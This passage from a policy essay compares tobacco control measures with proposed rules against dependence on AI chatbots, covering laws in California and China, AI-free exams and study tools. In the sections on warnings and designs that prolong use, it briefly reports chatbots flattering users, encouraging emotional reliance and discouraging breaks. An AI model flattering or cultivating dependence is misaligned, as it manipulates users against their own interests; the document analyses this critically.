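The news had a larger effect over a longer period. The 34% cut over eleven years that Becker and Murphy cited probably overstates the report's own effect, because those years also brought warning labels on packets and anti-smoking messages on television.

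Many smokers found it easier to calm their fears by switching to filter cigarettes, and later to "light" ones, than by quitting. Tobacco companies promoted light cigarettes as gentler, but people who smoked them drew harder or covered the tiny air holes in the filter with their fingers, and took in about as much tar as before.

### Taxes

A tax affects smokers whether or not they believe the health warnings. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015) reports that estimates for cigarettes generally lie between −0.3 and −0.5, so a 10% price rise cuts sales by 3% to 5%. Some newer estimates are smaller.

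Suppose, with invented prices, that a pack costs £10, of which £7 is tax, and that a town buys a million packs a year. The government adds £2 of tax and shops pass it all on, so the price rises by 20%. With an elasticity of −0.4:

- Sales fall by 20 × 0.4 = 8%, to 920,000 packs.
- Smokers spend £11.04 million instead of £10 million.
- The government collects 920,000 × £9 = £8.28 million instead of £7 million.

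The tax raises money for the finance ministry while reducing smoking, which helps explain why governments were willing to keep raising it. About half the fall in sales usually comes from people who quit or never start, and the rest from smokers who cut down. If 20% of the town's adults smoked before the tax, a little over 19% would smoke after it.

That is a small effect for a large tax rise. At the same elasticity, even doubling the price would cut sales by only about a quarter, so no single tax rise could have taken Britain from 45% of adults smoking to under 10%. Britain instead raised its tobacco duty faster than inflation in many years since the early 1990s.

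Smokers can also avoid part of the cost. Some switch to cheaper brands or roll their own, and tobacco companies have helped them by widening the price gap between their cheapest and most expensive cigarettes. In Australia, where taxes have made cigarettes among the most expensive in the world, criminal gangs run a large black market.

### Advertising and counter-advertising

Cigarette advertising recruited new smokers and made the habit look normal and attractive. Studies of rich countries suggest that a complete ban on advertising and promotion cuts smoking by about 7%. Partial bans do little, because companies move their money to whatever remains legal, such as billboards or sponsorship of motor racing.

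The American ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio may have backfired at first. From 1967 the federal government required broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements to carry anti-smoking messages free of charge. Smoking per person fell by about 7% over the next three years. Congress then banned these advertisements from January 1971. Broadcasters no longer had to carry the anti-smoking messages, most of which disappeared, and by 1973 smoking per person had risen by about 4%. Other things changed in those years too, but the timing suggests that the messages had put off more smokers than the advertisements attracted.

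Later campaigns paid for their own airtime. The CDC estimates that its advertisements with Terrie Hall and other former smokers led about a million Americans, roughly one smoker in forty, to quit for good between 2012 and 2018. The estimate depends on surveys comparing people who saw more of the advertisements with people who saw fewer. The effect also fades when funding stops. When England froze its mass-media campaigns in 2010, calls to the national quitline fell by around two-thirds.

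### Smoke-free laws, and smokers who came to support them

A smoke-free law removes occasions for smoking. A drinker who has always smoked with a pint has to go outside to do it, and someone trying to quit can spend an evening in a pub where nobody else is smoking. In March 2004, Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs.

For *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution* (2006), Fong, Hyland and colleagues telephoned 769 smokers in Ireland shortly before the country's smoke-free law took effect and again eight or nine months afterwards. The share who said people were smoking in pubs fell from 98% to 5%. About 46% said the law had made them more likely to quit, and 80% of those who had quit by the second survey said it had helped.

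People are not very good at judging why they did something, and studies that compare places with and without bans find smaller effects than people's own accounts suggest. Odermatt and Stutzer report that early reviews found sizeable effects, whereas more careful recent studies find that bans reduce smoking only slightly. Bans seem to have changed where people smoked much more than whether they smoked. In Ireland, the share of smokers' homes with a smoking ban rose after the law, despite worries that smokers would smoke more at home around their children.

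More surprisingly, the share of Irish smokers who wanted a total ban in pubs rose from 13% before the law to 46% afterwards. *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand* and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* found similar changes in smokers' opinions.

| Country | Place covered | Smokers in favour of a ban before the law | Smokers in favour afterwards |
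|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Pubs | 13% | 46% |
| Ireland | Restaurants | 45% | 77% |
| Ireland | Workplaces | 43% | 67% |
| New Zealand | Pubs and bars | 22% | 42% |
| France | Workplaces | 41.5% | 54.3% after one year, 68.5% after five |

Some smokers had probably expected empty pubs or miserable evenings and found that stepping outside was bearable. Others may have discovered that they too liked eating in clean air. Smokers could also approve of the law without agreeing with every part of it. In Ireland, 83% of smokers called it a good or very good thing, although most still opposed a total ban in pubs.

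Support that appears only after a change is weaker evidence than it looks, because people get used to things. The later Ruth's contentment with her chatbot proves little for the same reason. But Irish smokers had drunk in pubs with and without smoking and had heard months of public argument on both sides. Their change of mind looks more like learning than like Ruth's, which happened gradually, without her noticing.

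### Making smoking unusual

Many of these measures also served denormalisation, the attempt to make a common habit socially unusual or unwelcome. *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers*, a study of Scotland's 2006 ban, quotes the Scottish government's hope that people would come to reject smoking as an "outdated and unfashionable practice". The ban's main purpose was to protect workers, but ministers plainly also wanted it to change attitudes to smoking.

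Quitting spreads because people copy one another. A teenager who rarely sees an adult smoke has less reason to try it, and a smoker whose friends have quit has nobody to smoke with. In *The Collective Dynamics of Smoking in a Large Social Network* (2008), Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler traced more than 12,000 connected people in Massachusetts over 32 years and found that they tended to quit in clusters. A person's chance of smoking fell by 67% when their spouse quit and by 36% when a friend quit. Some of this may be because similar people befriend each other and hear the same news at the same time.

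Nobody has a good estimate of the separate effect of denormalisation, because every tax, ban and anti-smoking advertisement contributes to it. It also has a drawback that other measures lack. Smokers who feel ashamed may hide the habit from their doctors, and as smoking becomes a mark of poverty, contempt for smokers can turn into contempt for the poor.

### Patches, medicines and vapes

Quitting aids deal with attachment most directly, by treating the craving. A nicotine patch or gum supplies some of the drug without the smoke, and the user gradually cuts the dose. Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials, estimates that about 4 in 100 people who try to quit with no help or with advice alone stop for at least six months. About 6 in 100 do so with patches, gum or similar products, and 8 to 11 in 100 with e-cigarettes that contain nicotine.

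These aids improve a smoker's chances of quitting a good deal, but most attempts still fail. Most former smokers quit without an aid, because far more people try that way. Tobacco control often worked by getting people to try again. A smoker with a 4% chance of quitting on each attempt has about a one-in-three chance of quitting within ten attempts.

Vaping imitates smoking as well as supplying nicotine. The user still inhales, feels the nicotine within seconds and has something to hold. In a trial at English stop-smoking clinics, 18% of smokers given e-cigarettes were off cigarettes a year later, against 9.9% of those given patches, gum or similar products. Among those who had quit, 80% of the e-cigarette group were still vaping, while 9% of the other group were still using their nicotine products. So vaping helped smokers partly by letting them stay attached to nicotine while they gave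 up the smoke that causes most of the disease.

Light cigarettes had been sold with a similar promise and failed to deliver it, but unlike e-cigarettes, they burned tobacco. Scientists agree that vaping is much less harmful than smoking, though nobody yet knows the effects of vaping for several decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) worries about people who never smoked. UN News (2025) quotes its official Etienne Krug as saying that e-cigarettes were "hooking kids on nicotine earlier".

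### Quitting and never starting

Smoking falls when smokers quit and when young people don't start, and researchers have argued about which mattered more. In *‘S’-shaped curve*, Beard, West and colleagues (2019) used official surveys to track both in Great Britain.

| | 1973 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who smoked cigarettes | 47.9% | 15.8% |
| People who had ever smoked regularly and had since quit | 25.7% | 62.3% |
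| People aged 18 to 24 who had ever smoked regularly | 58.5% | 26.3% |

By these figures, quitting accounts for roughly three-fifths of the fall in smoking and never starting for two-fifths. In 1973 about 64% of all adults had smoked regularly at some time, and by 2016 about 42% had. If nobody had become more likely to quit, the fall in starting would have brought smoking down to 31%. If people had kept starting at the old rate, the rise in quitting would have brought it down to 24%. The estimate averages the shares from these two calculations. It slightly overstates quitting's share, because smokers die younger than people who have quit and so drop out of the surveys sooner.

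American figures also show the importance of quitting. According to *Monitoring the Increase in the U.S. Smoking Cessation Rate*, about 3.5% of smokers quit each year between 2002 and 2007, and 4.2% between 2008 and 2013. The rate rose again between 2014 and 2019. Small differences in the annual rate add up. At 3.5% a year, 30% of smokers have quit after a decade, compared with about 35% at 4.2%.

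Some experts had expected progress to slow, because the people who found it easy to quit would go first and leave behind a hard core of smokers. The decline in British smoking did stall in the 1990s, and more young people started smoking. But after the government published its first comprehensive tobacco plan in 1998, smoking rates began to fall again, by about 0.67 percentage points a year. From 2013 the share of past and present smokers who had quit rose faster than ever, by 2.4 points a year. Beard and colleagues conclude that it did not become harder to get the remaining smokers to quit. They are more cautious about the cause, because the timing is consistent with the 1998 plan having worked but does not prove it.

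In the long run, preventing people from starting to smoke matters more than helping smokers quit, because each generation replaces the last. *Finding the optimal mix of smoking initiation and cessation interventions* cites a Surgeon General's finding that nearly 90% of adult smokers started before they were 18, and almost all by 26, so someone who hasn't smoked by that age will probably never need to quit. But a fall in the number of people who start takes decades to reduce lung cancer deaths, whereas a smoker who quits at fifty lowers his risk within a few years.

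Minimum purchase ages help keep teenagers from starting to smoke. In October 2007 England raised the minimum age for buying cigarettes from 16 to 18, and smoking among those aged 16 and 17 fell from about 24% to about 17%. It fell much less among older people, which suggests that the new age limit mattered more than that year's indoor smoking ban.

### Whether the measures made smokers happier

In the early 1990s, eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit, and most regretted having started. A tax or a ban might have helped them quit, or it might only have taken away something they liked. We can't tell which from sales figures, so some economists have instead asked people how happy they are.

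Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, used surveys from the United States (1973–1998) and Canada (1985–1998). They estimated how likely each person was to smoke from age, income, education and other details, because a comparison of current smokers before and after a tax would have left out those who quit. Then they checked whether likely smokers became happier relative to other people when their state or province raised its tax.

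Likely smokers did become happier. In the United States, each extra cent of tax on a pack cut the chance that a likely smoker was unhappy by 0.156 percentage points. A tax of 50 cents would have made likely smokers as happy as everyone else, an improvement about as large as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest. An effect this large is hard to believe, because by the same calculations a tax of 10 cents cuts smoking by about 6% but smokers' unhappiness by about 10%. Either people who went on smoking would have to become happier too, or the few who quit would have to become much happier.

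Odermatt and Stutzer reached nearly the opposite result for 40 European countries and regions, using answers from 629,930 people between 1990 and 2011. When the price rose by half, the satisfaction of someone almost certain to smoke fell by about 0.09 points on a four-point scale. Smoking bans made no clear difference to smokers' satisfaction overall, but smokers who had recently tried and failed to quit were more satisfied where bans were in force.

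They suggest that Gruber and Mullainathan may have credited taxes with the effects of smoking bans and other measures introduced at about the same time. Their own results fit a theory in which cues set off cravings. In that theory, a smoker with a craving will pay almost any price, so a tax makes him poorer without helping him resist, while a smoke-free pub removes the cue. Gruber and Köszegi's theory, in which people keep putting off quitting, predicts that taxes help too.

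*Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being* (Leicester and Levell, 2016) studied Britain, and *Do Cigarette Taxes and Smoke-Free Air Laws Affect Subjective Well-Being?* (Callison, Nikaj and Zhao, 2018) gave preliminary results for the United States. The four studies disagree about both measures.

| Study | Place | Effect of higher taxes or prices on smokers | Effect of smoking bans on smokers |
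|---|---|---|---|
| Gruber and Mullainathan | United States and Canada | Less unhappy | Not studied |
| Odermatt and Stutzer | Europe | Less satisfied | No clear effect overall, but a gain for those who had failed to quit |
| Leicester and Levell | Britain | Modest gain compared with non-smokers | No clear effect |
| Callison and colleagues | United States | Less satisfied, mostly for a time | Less satisfied, mostly for a time |

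A government that says its cigarette taxes make smokers happier therefore goes beyond the evidence. The evidence on bans is more favorable, since none of these studies found that they left smokers lastingly miserable. Satisfaction surveys also miss the largest benefit, which is longer life. A man who quits at 45 and lives to 80 instead of dying at 65 gains fifteen years, but the surveys record only how he feels when he answers.

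### Smokers' rights and a ban that never began

Some smokers fought back. Forest, a British group that got most of its money from tobacco companies, has campaigned for them since 1979. In the United States, a public relations firm set up the National Smokers Alliance in 1993 with money from Philip Morris. Still, more than half of American states passed laws that limit employers' power to punish staff for smoking in their own time.

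The smokers' rights movement did not stop smoke-free laws from spreading. Tobacco companies could pay for offices and leaflets, but they were trying to organise people who mostly wished they didn't smoke. Sincere objectors such as Anne Wortham spoke for a minority even among smokers.

New Zealand shows that popular measures can still fail. In December 2022 its parliament passed a law that would have banned shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. It would also have removed almost all the nicotine from cigarettes and cut the number of shops selling them from about 6,000 to 600. A new coalition government repealed the law in February 2024, before any of these measures had taken effect. The prime minister warned of a black market, and the finance minister had said that the extra tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. Tobacco revenue had made it easy for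 governments to tax cigarettes, but it also gave them a reason to keep cigarettes on sale.

We can't tell from the repeal whether a generational ban works, because no country had tried one yet. In November 2025, the Maldives became the first country to put one into force, for people born from 2007 onwards.

### Who still smokes

Tobacco control did least for poorer people. In the mid-1960s, about 34% of American college graduates smoked, compared with 37% of people who had not finished high school. By 2021, only about 3% of people with a graduate degree smoked, compared with about 31% of those whose highest qualification was the GED, a certificate for people who left high school early. The categories differ between the two dates, but not by enough to explain so large a change. UC San Diego reports that in a study of 1.77 million Americans, differences in smoking between educational groups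 persisted from the 1990s to 2022.

Surveys in England have found that poorer smokers try to quit about as often as richer smokers but are roughly half as likely to succeed. Poorer smokers tend to be more dependent on nicotine, to live and work among other smokers, and to have more worries that a cigarette seems to relieve. Advice and health news leave the difficulty of quitting to the smoker, so they help richer smokers most.

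Tobacco taxes are one of the few measures that narrow the gap in smoking between rich and poor, because people with less money respond more strongly to price. But poor smokers who do not quit pay a much larger share of their income in tax than rich ones do. A fair policy would spend some of that revenue on helping them stop.

### Smoking in late 2026

According to WHO (2025), 33.1% of people aged 15 and over used tobacco in 2000, 26.2% did in 2010 and 19.5% did in 2024. Tobacco use has fallen much faster among women than men, and 6.6% of women now use it compared with 32.5% of men. Governments aimed to cut the 2010 rate by 30% by 2025, and the world is on course for a cut of about 27%. Tobacco use is rising in 12 countries.

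Because the world's population has grown, the number of tobacco users has fallen more slowly than the rate of use, from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024. These figures exclude e-cigarettes. Fortune (2026) reports that about 7% of adults in the United States vape, not far below the share who smoke.

Britain is about to try a policy that New Zealand abandoned. The Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will be an offence anywhere in the United Kingdom for shops to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, or for adults to buy it for them (Department of Health and Social Care, *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers*, 2026). The minimum age will in effect rise by one year every year, so in 2060 a shop could sell cigarettes to a 52-year-old but not to a 50-year-old. Shops may still sell vapes to anyone aged 18 or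 over.

The law avoids the problem of attachment almost entirely, because it takes nothing from anyone who can buy cigarettes legally today and punishes sellers rather than smokers. A liberal such as Mill would still object that a 40-year-old in 2050 will be an adult who knows the risks. The law's defenders can answer that hardly anyone takes up smoking at 40, so few people would use the freedom it removes.

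### From proof to decline

Doll and Hill published their evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. Americans cut back briefly in 1953 and 1954, but smoking climbed to a peak in 1963, and more than four in ten adults still smoked in 1965. That share did not halve until about 2005, and it halved again in the next twenty years.

Britain, where the evidence came from, was no quicker to act. Nearly half of British adults smoked in 1973, and the government did not publish a comprehensive tobacco control plan until 1998. England's pubs became smoke-free in 2007, 57 years after Doll and Hill's paper came out.

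## Which tobacco measures could reduce AI dependence

Chatbot laws came much faster than smoking bans in pubs. California's first, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, just over three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers were responding mainly to the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Most of the new rules therefore protect children from companion chatbots, and hardly any would affect Ruth.

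Most tobacco measures have some counterpart for AI, though a few exist only as proposals.

| Tobacco measure | AI version | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Health warnings | Notices that the user is talking to AI, and reminders to take a break | California, China, OpenAI |
| Minimum purchase age | No companion chatbots, or limited use of them, for under-18s | China, Character.AI, and California from July 2027 |
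| Removing nicotine from cigarettes | Less flattery and fewer features that prolong use | China, and California for under-18s from July 2027 |
| Smoke-free places | Exams, lessons or work without AI | Many teachers |
| Patches and e-cigarettes | Tools that leave users part of the work | Researchers and several AI companies |
| Taxes | A tax on using AI, or on replacing workers with it | Mostly a proposal |
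| Quitting | Giving up AI | Individuals |
| Health education | Practice at spotting AI's mistakes | Small courses |

### Warnings and break reminders

SB 243 requires companies to tell users they are talking to AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). China's rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, require a reminder after two hours of continuous use for users of any age. OpenAI has shown break reminders in long ChatGPT sessions since August 2025.

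These reminders might help someone who spends whole evenings in role-play. But they would not reach most of the young adults who told Milton and colleagues they were dependent, because those people used chatbots in short sessions several times a day. Someone who consults a chatbot for two minutes before every decision could do so forty times a day without seeing a reminder.

Telling people they are talking to a machine may not change much either. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a flattering reply swayed people just as much when they believed an AI had written it. Someone who grieves for an AI husband already knows he is software. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes a Chinese academic who wants systems to tell confused users "This is a machine, not a real person". That could help the few who have forgotten they are talking to a machine, and perhaps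 young children.

A warning also needs to name a definite harm. Cigarette packets can carry the warning that smoking causes lung cancer, but the best evidence about chatbots would support something like "students who practised with this did worse in the exam", which would mean little to an adult using one to plan a holiday.

### Age limits and time limits

California has already decided that SB 243 was too weak. In September 2026 it passed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. Most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits under-18s by default to one hour a session and two hours a day, and turns notifications off. Chatbots generally may not use what a child said in one conversation to shape the next, with exceptions for 16- and 17-year-olds. Only a parent can change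 these settings.

The parental lock is important. TikTok once gave teenagers a one-hour daily limit that they could bypass by typing a code. In the company's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. But the two-hour limit in Adam's Law applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a teenager who reaches it can open a rival's app, much as a smoker can change brands.

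Age limits also require companies to know who is a child. A shopkeeper can glance at a customer's face or driving licence and forget it, but a website has to ask every user, including adults, for a document, a facial scan or a signal from their phone. California's draft rules for websites would accept methods that confirm a user's age and reveal nothing else. If those methods work, they would remove much of the privacy objection. A company can avoid age checks by applying the children's protections to everyone.

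Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many of the nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety copy measures that already failed on social media, including age checks and blanket bans. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy institute, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. New York's legislature voted in June 2026 to go further than California and bar companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025.

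A minimum age worked for cigarettes partly because people who reach their mid-twenties without smoking hardly ever start. Nobody has shown that the same is true of AI. The software developers who refused to work without AI for METR's experiment formed the habit as experienced adults, and so did Ruth. An age limit might protect children while they are still learning to write, calculate and make friends, but it probably wouldn't stop them from relying on AI later.

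### What happened when China limited attachment

China has gone furthest in trying to limit attachment itself. Companies may not design human-like AI services to make users of any age emotionally dependent or to replace their real relationships. They must warn users who show signs of overdependence. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other human-like services. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* contrasts this with the United States, where no law specifically forbids companies from encouraging dependence in adults.

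The largest companies responded by removing the product. Doubao (about 345 million monthly users in March) and Qwen (about 166 million) shut down user-created characters with about ten days' notice. Some of these characters imitated dead relatives. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Li Linlin, aged 24, cried for days over the loss of an AI boyfriend after exchanging about 700,000 words with it over two years. Other users complained to the authorities or tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old conversations to other apps.

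Many may succeed. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, sent its users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which consists entirely of such characters. Smaller apps also carried on, so in the first weeks people seemed to be switching apps more than cutting back. Maoxiang's mode for minors offers only four characters, all tutors, but a child can avoid it by registering with an adult's identity number.

The shutdown also took away something useful. Song Wenxin, a designer who was not especially attached to AI, told reporters that it had been patient company when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. A companion may have eased one user's loneliness and deepened another's, but the shutdown cut off both. Many Irish smokers surveyed before and after the pub smoking ban came to support it. If researchers asked Li and Song the same questions a year apart, their answers would be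 better evidence of the shutdown's effects than the grief users expressed in the first month.

### Designs that prolong use

Removing flattery and appeals to the user's affection from chatbots is the nearest equivalent of removing nicotine from cigarettes, as New Zealand planned to do. Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from praising children excessively, discouraging them from taking breaks, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support or simulating romantic interest. China forbids "excessively catering to users" of any age in ways that make them dependent.

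Companies can make their chatbots less flattering when they want to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. But it is hard to write a rule about how much praise is excessive. A regulator could instead use Cheng and colleagues' test, which measures how often a chatbot sides with someone most people think is in the wrong. It could then require companies to lower that rate, as governments once set limits on tar in cigarettes.

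The existing laws are vaguer. China requires companies to file a safety assessment covering eight areas, but emotional dependence is not one of them. California will require independent audits. These will be confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028. Nobody yet knows whether auditors will treat a chatbot's flattery as a fault.

Another California law signed in September requires social media platforms to stop offering under-16s "addictive" features such as endless scrolling, or to bar them from the platform. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the law, arguing that its definition is so broad that it amounts to a ban, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. A similarly broad rule for chatbots could restrict useful features such as memory.

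Companies also influence these definitions. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, while a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers eased its requirements. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. A tobacco company could similarly have asked lawmakers for a definition of cigarettes that excluded its own products.

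### AI-free exams, classrooms and workplaces

Teachers have adopted the closest equivalent to a smoke-free place, the handwritten exam in class. After students began using AI to write take-home essays, some instructors bought software to detect it, and students found other software to defeat the detectors. Many instructors have now gone back to handwritten exams, according to the economist Paul Krugman. A ban on AI in an exam hall is easy to enforce, like a smoking ban in a pub, because anyone in the room can see whether someone is breaking it.

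Such exams could also make it easier for the Bakers and the Shahs to escape their trap. If the school bases most of the mark on an exam taken without AI, a girl who uses AI for homework still loses 4 points of learning, but homework can put her only 2 points ahead or behind, instead of 6.

| Who uses AI | The Bakers | The Shahs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither family | 0 | 0 |
| Only the Bakers | −2 | −2 |
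| Only the Shahs | −2 | −2 |
| Both families | −4 | −4 |

Now the Bakers do better without AI whatever the Shahs do, at 0 instead of −2, or −2 instead of −4. Neither family has to trust the other, and the school has not banned AI at home. This works only if the families recognize the loss of learning, and the parents who told researchers about AI disagreed about whether any learning is lost. It also fails if the exam tests something that students will never need to do unaided.

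Workplaces have a precedent in aviation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant autopilot use was weakening their skills. Clinics could have doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, if this did not harm patients. Ruth could judge one application in ten before looking at the chatbot's ranking. If the chatbot saves her an hour a day on applications, she would lose about six minutes of that. Dev, who has never judged a tenant himself, would get some practice by doing the same.

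Few employers have as strong a reason as an airline to pay for this, because a crash is expensive and public. Ruth's landlords would not notice any losses from a slow decline in her judgement.

### Tools that leave users part of the work

Just as a patch supplies nicotine without the smoke, an AI tool could help people without doing their thinking for them. In the Turkish trial, the tutor that gave hints avoided the loss of learning that the ordinary chatbot caused. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks students questions and leads them through a problem.

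The problem with study mode is that students can turn it off and ask for the answer. People used e-cigarettes because they gave almost the same pleasure as smoking, but a tool that makes its users work takes away part of what they wanted from it. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, most of the people given a chatbot said they mainly asked it for answers.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) measured this conflict in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to cut carbohydrates from meals by swapping ingredients, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the advice at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait, or click to ask for it, and they followed the AI's bad advice less often. The designs that protected people best also got the lowest ratings, so a company that picks designs by popularity would drop them.

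So such tools will probably spread where someone other than the user chooses them. A school can buy the tutor version for everyone, and an employer can set its software to hide the recommendation until employees have written down their own view. Ruth would have to choose these limits for herself, at the end of a long day, while a rival's office answers landlords within minutes.

### Why taxes and giving up transfer badly

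A tobacco tax works because every cigarette does damage, and because some smokers value their last few cigarettes of the day at little more than the price. Neither is true of AI. A student who asks for a hint might use as much computing, and so pay as much tax, as one who copies the answer, though only the student who copies learns less.

Many users also get far more from AI than they pay for it. Suppose Ruth pays £20 a month for a chatbot that saves her 20 hours, which she values at £15 each, or £300 in total. A tax that doubled the price would hardly affect her decision. She would cancel only if the price rose above £300, and a much lower price would drive out students, job-seekers and small charities that benefit from AI. James O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, argues that useful AI is already too scarce, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint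 behind a tax.

A tax on replacing workers is easier to defend because it targets one decision. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, each firm that automates a task ignores that doing so costs its nine rivals a total of $31.50 in lost sales. A tax of $31.50 on each job handed to AI would make every firm stop automating at the point that is best for the ten firms together. But a government would have to work out which jobs a firm had cut because of AI, and firms in countries without the tax could undercut those that paid it.

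Tobacco taxes attracted governments because they raised revenue, but with AI that revenue could be a danger. A government that relied on AI taxes would need its working citizens less, which is one of the losses described in the gradual disempowerment argument.

Abstinence would work even less well for AI. Smokers who quit get healthier whatever other people do, and employers don't require smoking. At work, though, colleagues who use AI change what managers expect of people who avoid it. The Next Web (2026) describes an eight-month study at an American technology firm with 200 staff, where AI sped up tasks, expectations rose, and people took on work that others had done. Product managers, for example, began writing code. Someone who stopped using AI there would have faced the same higher expectations.

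Cecile (2026), a programmer who expects AI to do terrible harm, still argues in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* that people can't boycott it out of existence. But cutting down may suit someone whose dependence is personal. A person who confides in a chatbot every night can call a friend instead without losing work.

### Teaching people to resist

Education may not do much to reduce AI dependence. In the parent experiments, a warning that AI harms reasoning increased parents' support for a ban but barely changed what they would pay for a subscription. Education still seems the gentlest remedy, and a liberal such as Mill would prefer it to any ban.

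Lessons might change how people use AI, however, even if they don't change whether they use it. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that people need to be fooled under safe conditions because telling them about AI's failures is not enough. The idea comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who proposed in 1961 that people who practise answering a weak form of an argument can resist a stronger one later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Researchers have tried this on misinformation by showing about 5.4 million people YouTube advertisements, 90-second videos about common tricks such as scapegoating, and viewers got better at spotting those tricks.

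In Komissarov's courses, students sort tasks by risk and decide whether to accept an answer, check it or take it to an expert. They typically begin by trusting AI, grow frustrated when it embarrasses them, and end up trusting it only for some things. Komissarov reports this as an informal impression, without a comparison group, and says that nobody has tested the method on AI. He also admits that the course deals with judgement far more than with emotional attachment, which someone may feel even if they know precisely how a chatbot works.

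Ruth's case shows another limit. She stopped checking because she found so few mistakes. A course would give her a bad experience to remember, but the memory would fade after months of good answers, and better models will make fewer mistakes for her to learn from. Airport baggage screeners have a similar problem because they rarely see a real weapon, so their X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of one to keep them alert. The invented applicants that could test Ruth's judgement would also keep her reading if they arrived every week, probably better than a single course would.

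### Whether dependence will divide by class

Smoking became a habit of poorer people because richer smokers found it easier to quit. Sarah O'Connor, who writes about work for the Financial Times, suggested in a column of 21 April 2026 that the same may be happening with social media, as some people resist it and the least advantaged remain the most immersed. In *The addictive power of AI*, Clutterbuck (2026) summarises the column and asks whether the least advantaged will also come to depend most on AI to organise their lives.

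There are early signs that avoiding screens has become a privilege. The Oman Observer's *Thinking is a luxury good* notes that families who limit screens to protect their children's thinking are mostly wealthy, and that one Californian school known for restricting devices charges $34,000 a year for young children. In *The New Cognitive Aristocracy*, Hedoin considers the broader fears about technology probably exaggerated, but finds it plausible that a minority will sharpen its thinking while most people lose theirs.

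So far, AI use is more common among better-educated people, unlike smoking today. In a Pew survey in early 2025, 52% of Americans with a postgraduate degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those who had gone no further than high school. That could change, as it did with smoking, where the class gap opened only when graduates began to quit. But poorer people might also lose by having too little AI, as O'Malley worries, which was never a concern with cigarettes. They may end up with both too little useful AI and more dependence, if they rely on free chatbots funded by advertising, whose makers have the most reason to keep them talking.

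The divide may depend more on temperament than on income. Belshaw, in *Need for cognition*, reports David Brooks's view that people who enjoy mental effort will use AI to think more, and people who dislike it will use AI to think less. Consistent with this, Buçinca and colleagues found that their protective designs gave more help to people who enjoy thinking than to others. Measures that rely on willing users will therefore tend to help those who need help least. An AI-free exam or a school's choice of tutor reaches every pupil, whatever their parents earn and however much they enjoy mental effort.

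### Which measures would reach institutions

Nearly everything above deals with individuals using chatbots, including the two most ambitious laws. China's rules leave out AI for work, education, research and customer service, and Adam's Law exempts chatbots that employers provide only to their own staff. A country could enforce both laws perfectly, end most emotional dependence on AI, and still let AI run its courts and ministries.

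The smoke-free law is the tobacco measure that comes closest to addressing the institutional problem. It protected people who had not agreed to the smoke, just as Ruth's tenants have not agreed to her chatbot. It also protected pubs from losing business to competitors. A pub that banned smoking on its own could lose its smokers to the pub next door, but Ireland's law covered every pub. Similarly, a rule that a person must read and decide every application for a flat would add the extra hour of work to the costs of Ruth's rivals as well as her own. Landlords would pay a little more, and Ruth could do the careful work without losing them.

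The European Union has had a rule of this kind since 2018, giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. The obvious way to avoid the rule is to have someone click "approve". In December 2023 the EU's highest court partly closed that gap by ruling that an agency's automatic credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's ranking might count as the decision on a flat if Ruth only confirms it.

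Such a rule would be much harder to enforce than a smoking ban, because an inspector can't see whether Ruth has thought. Invented applicants would help here too, and similar tests could show whether officials, judges and doctors still decide the cases they sign.

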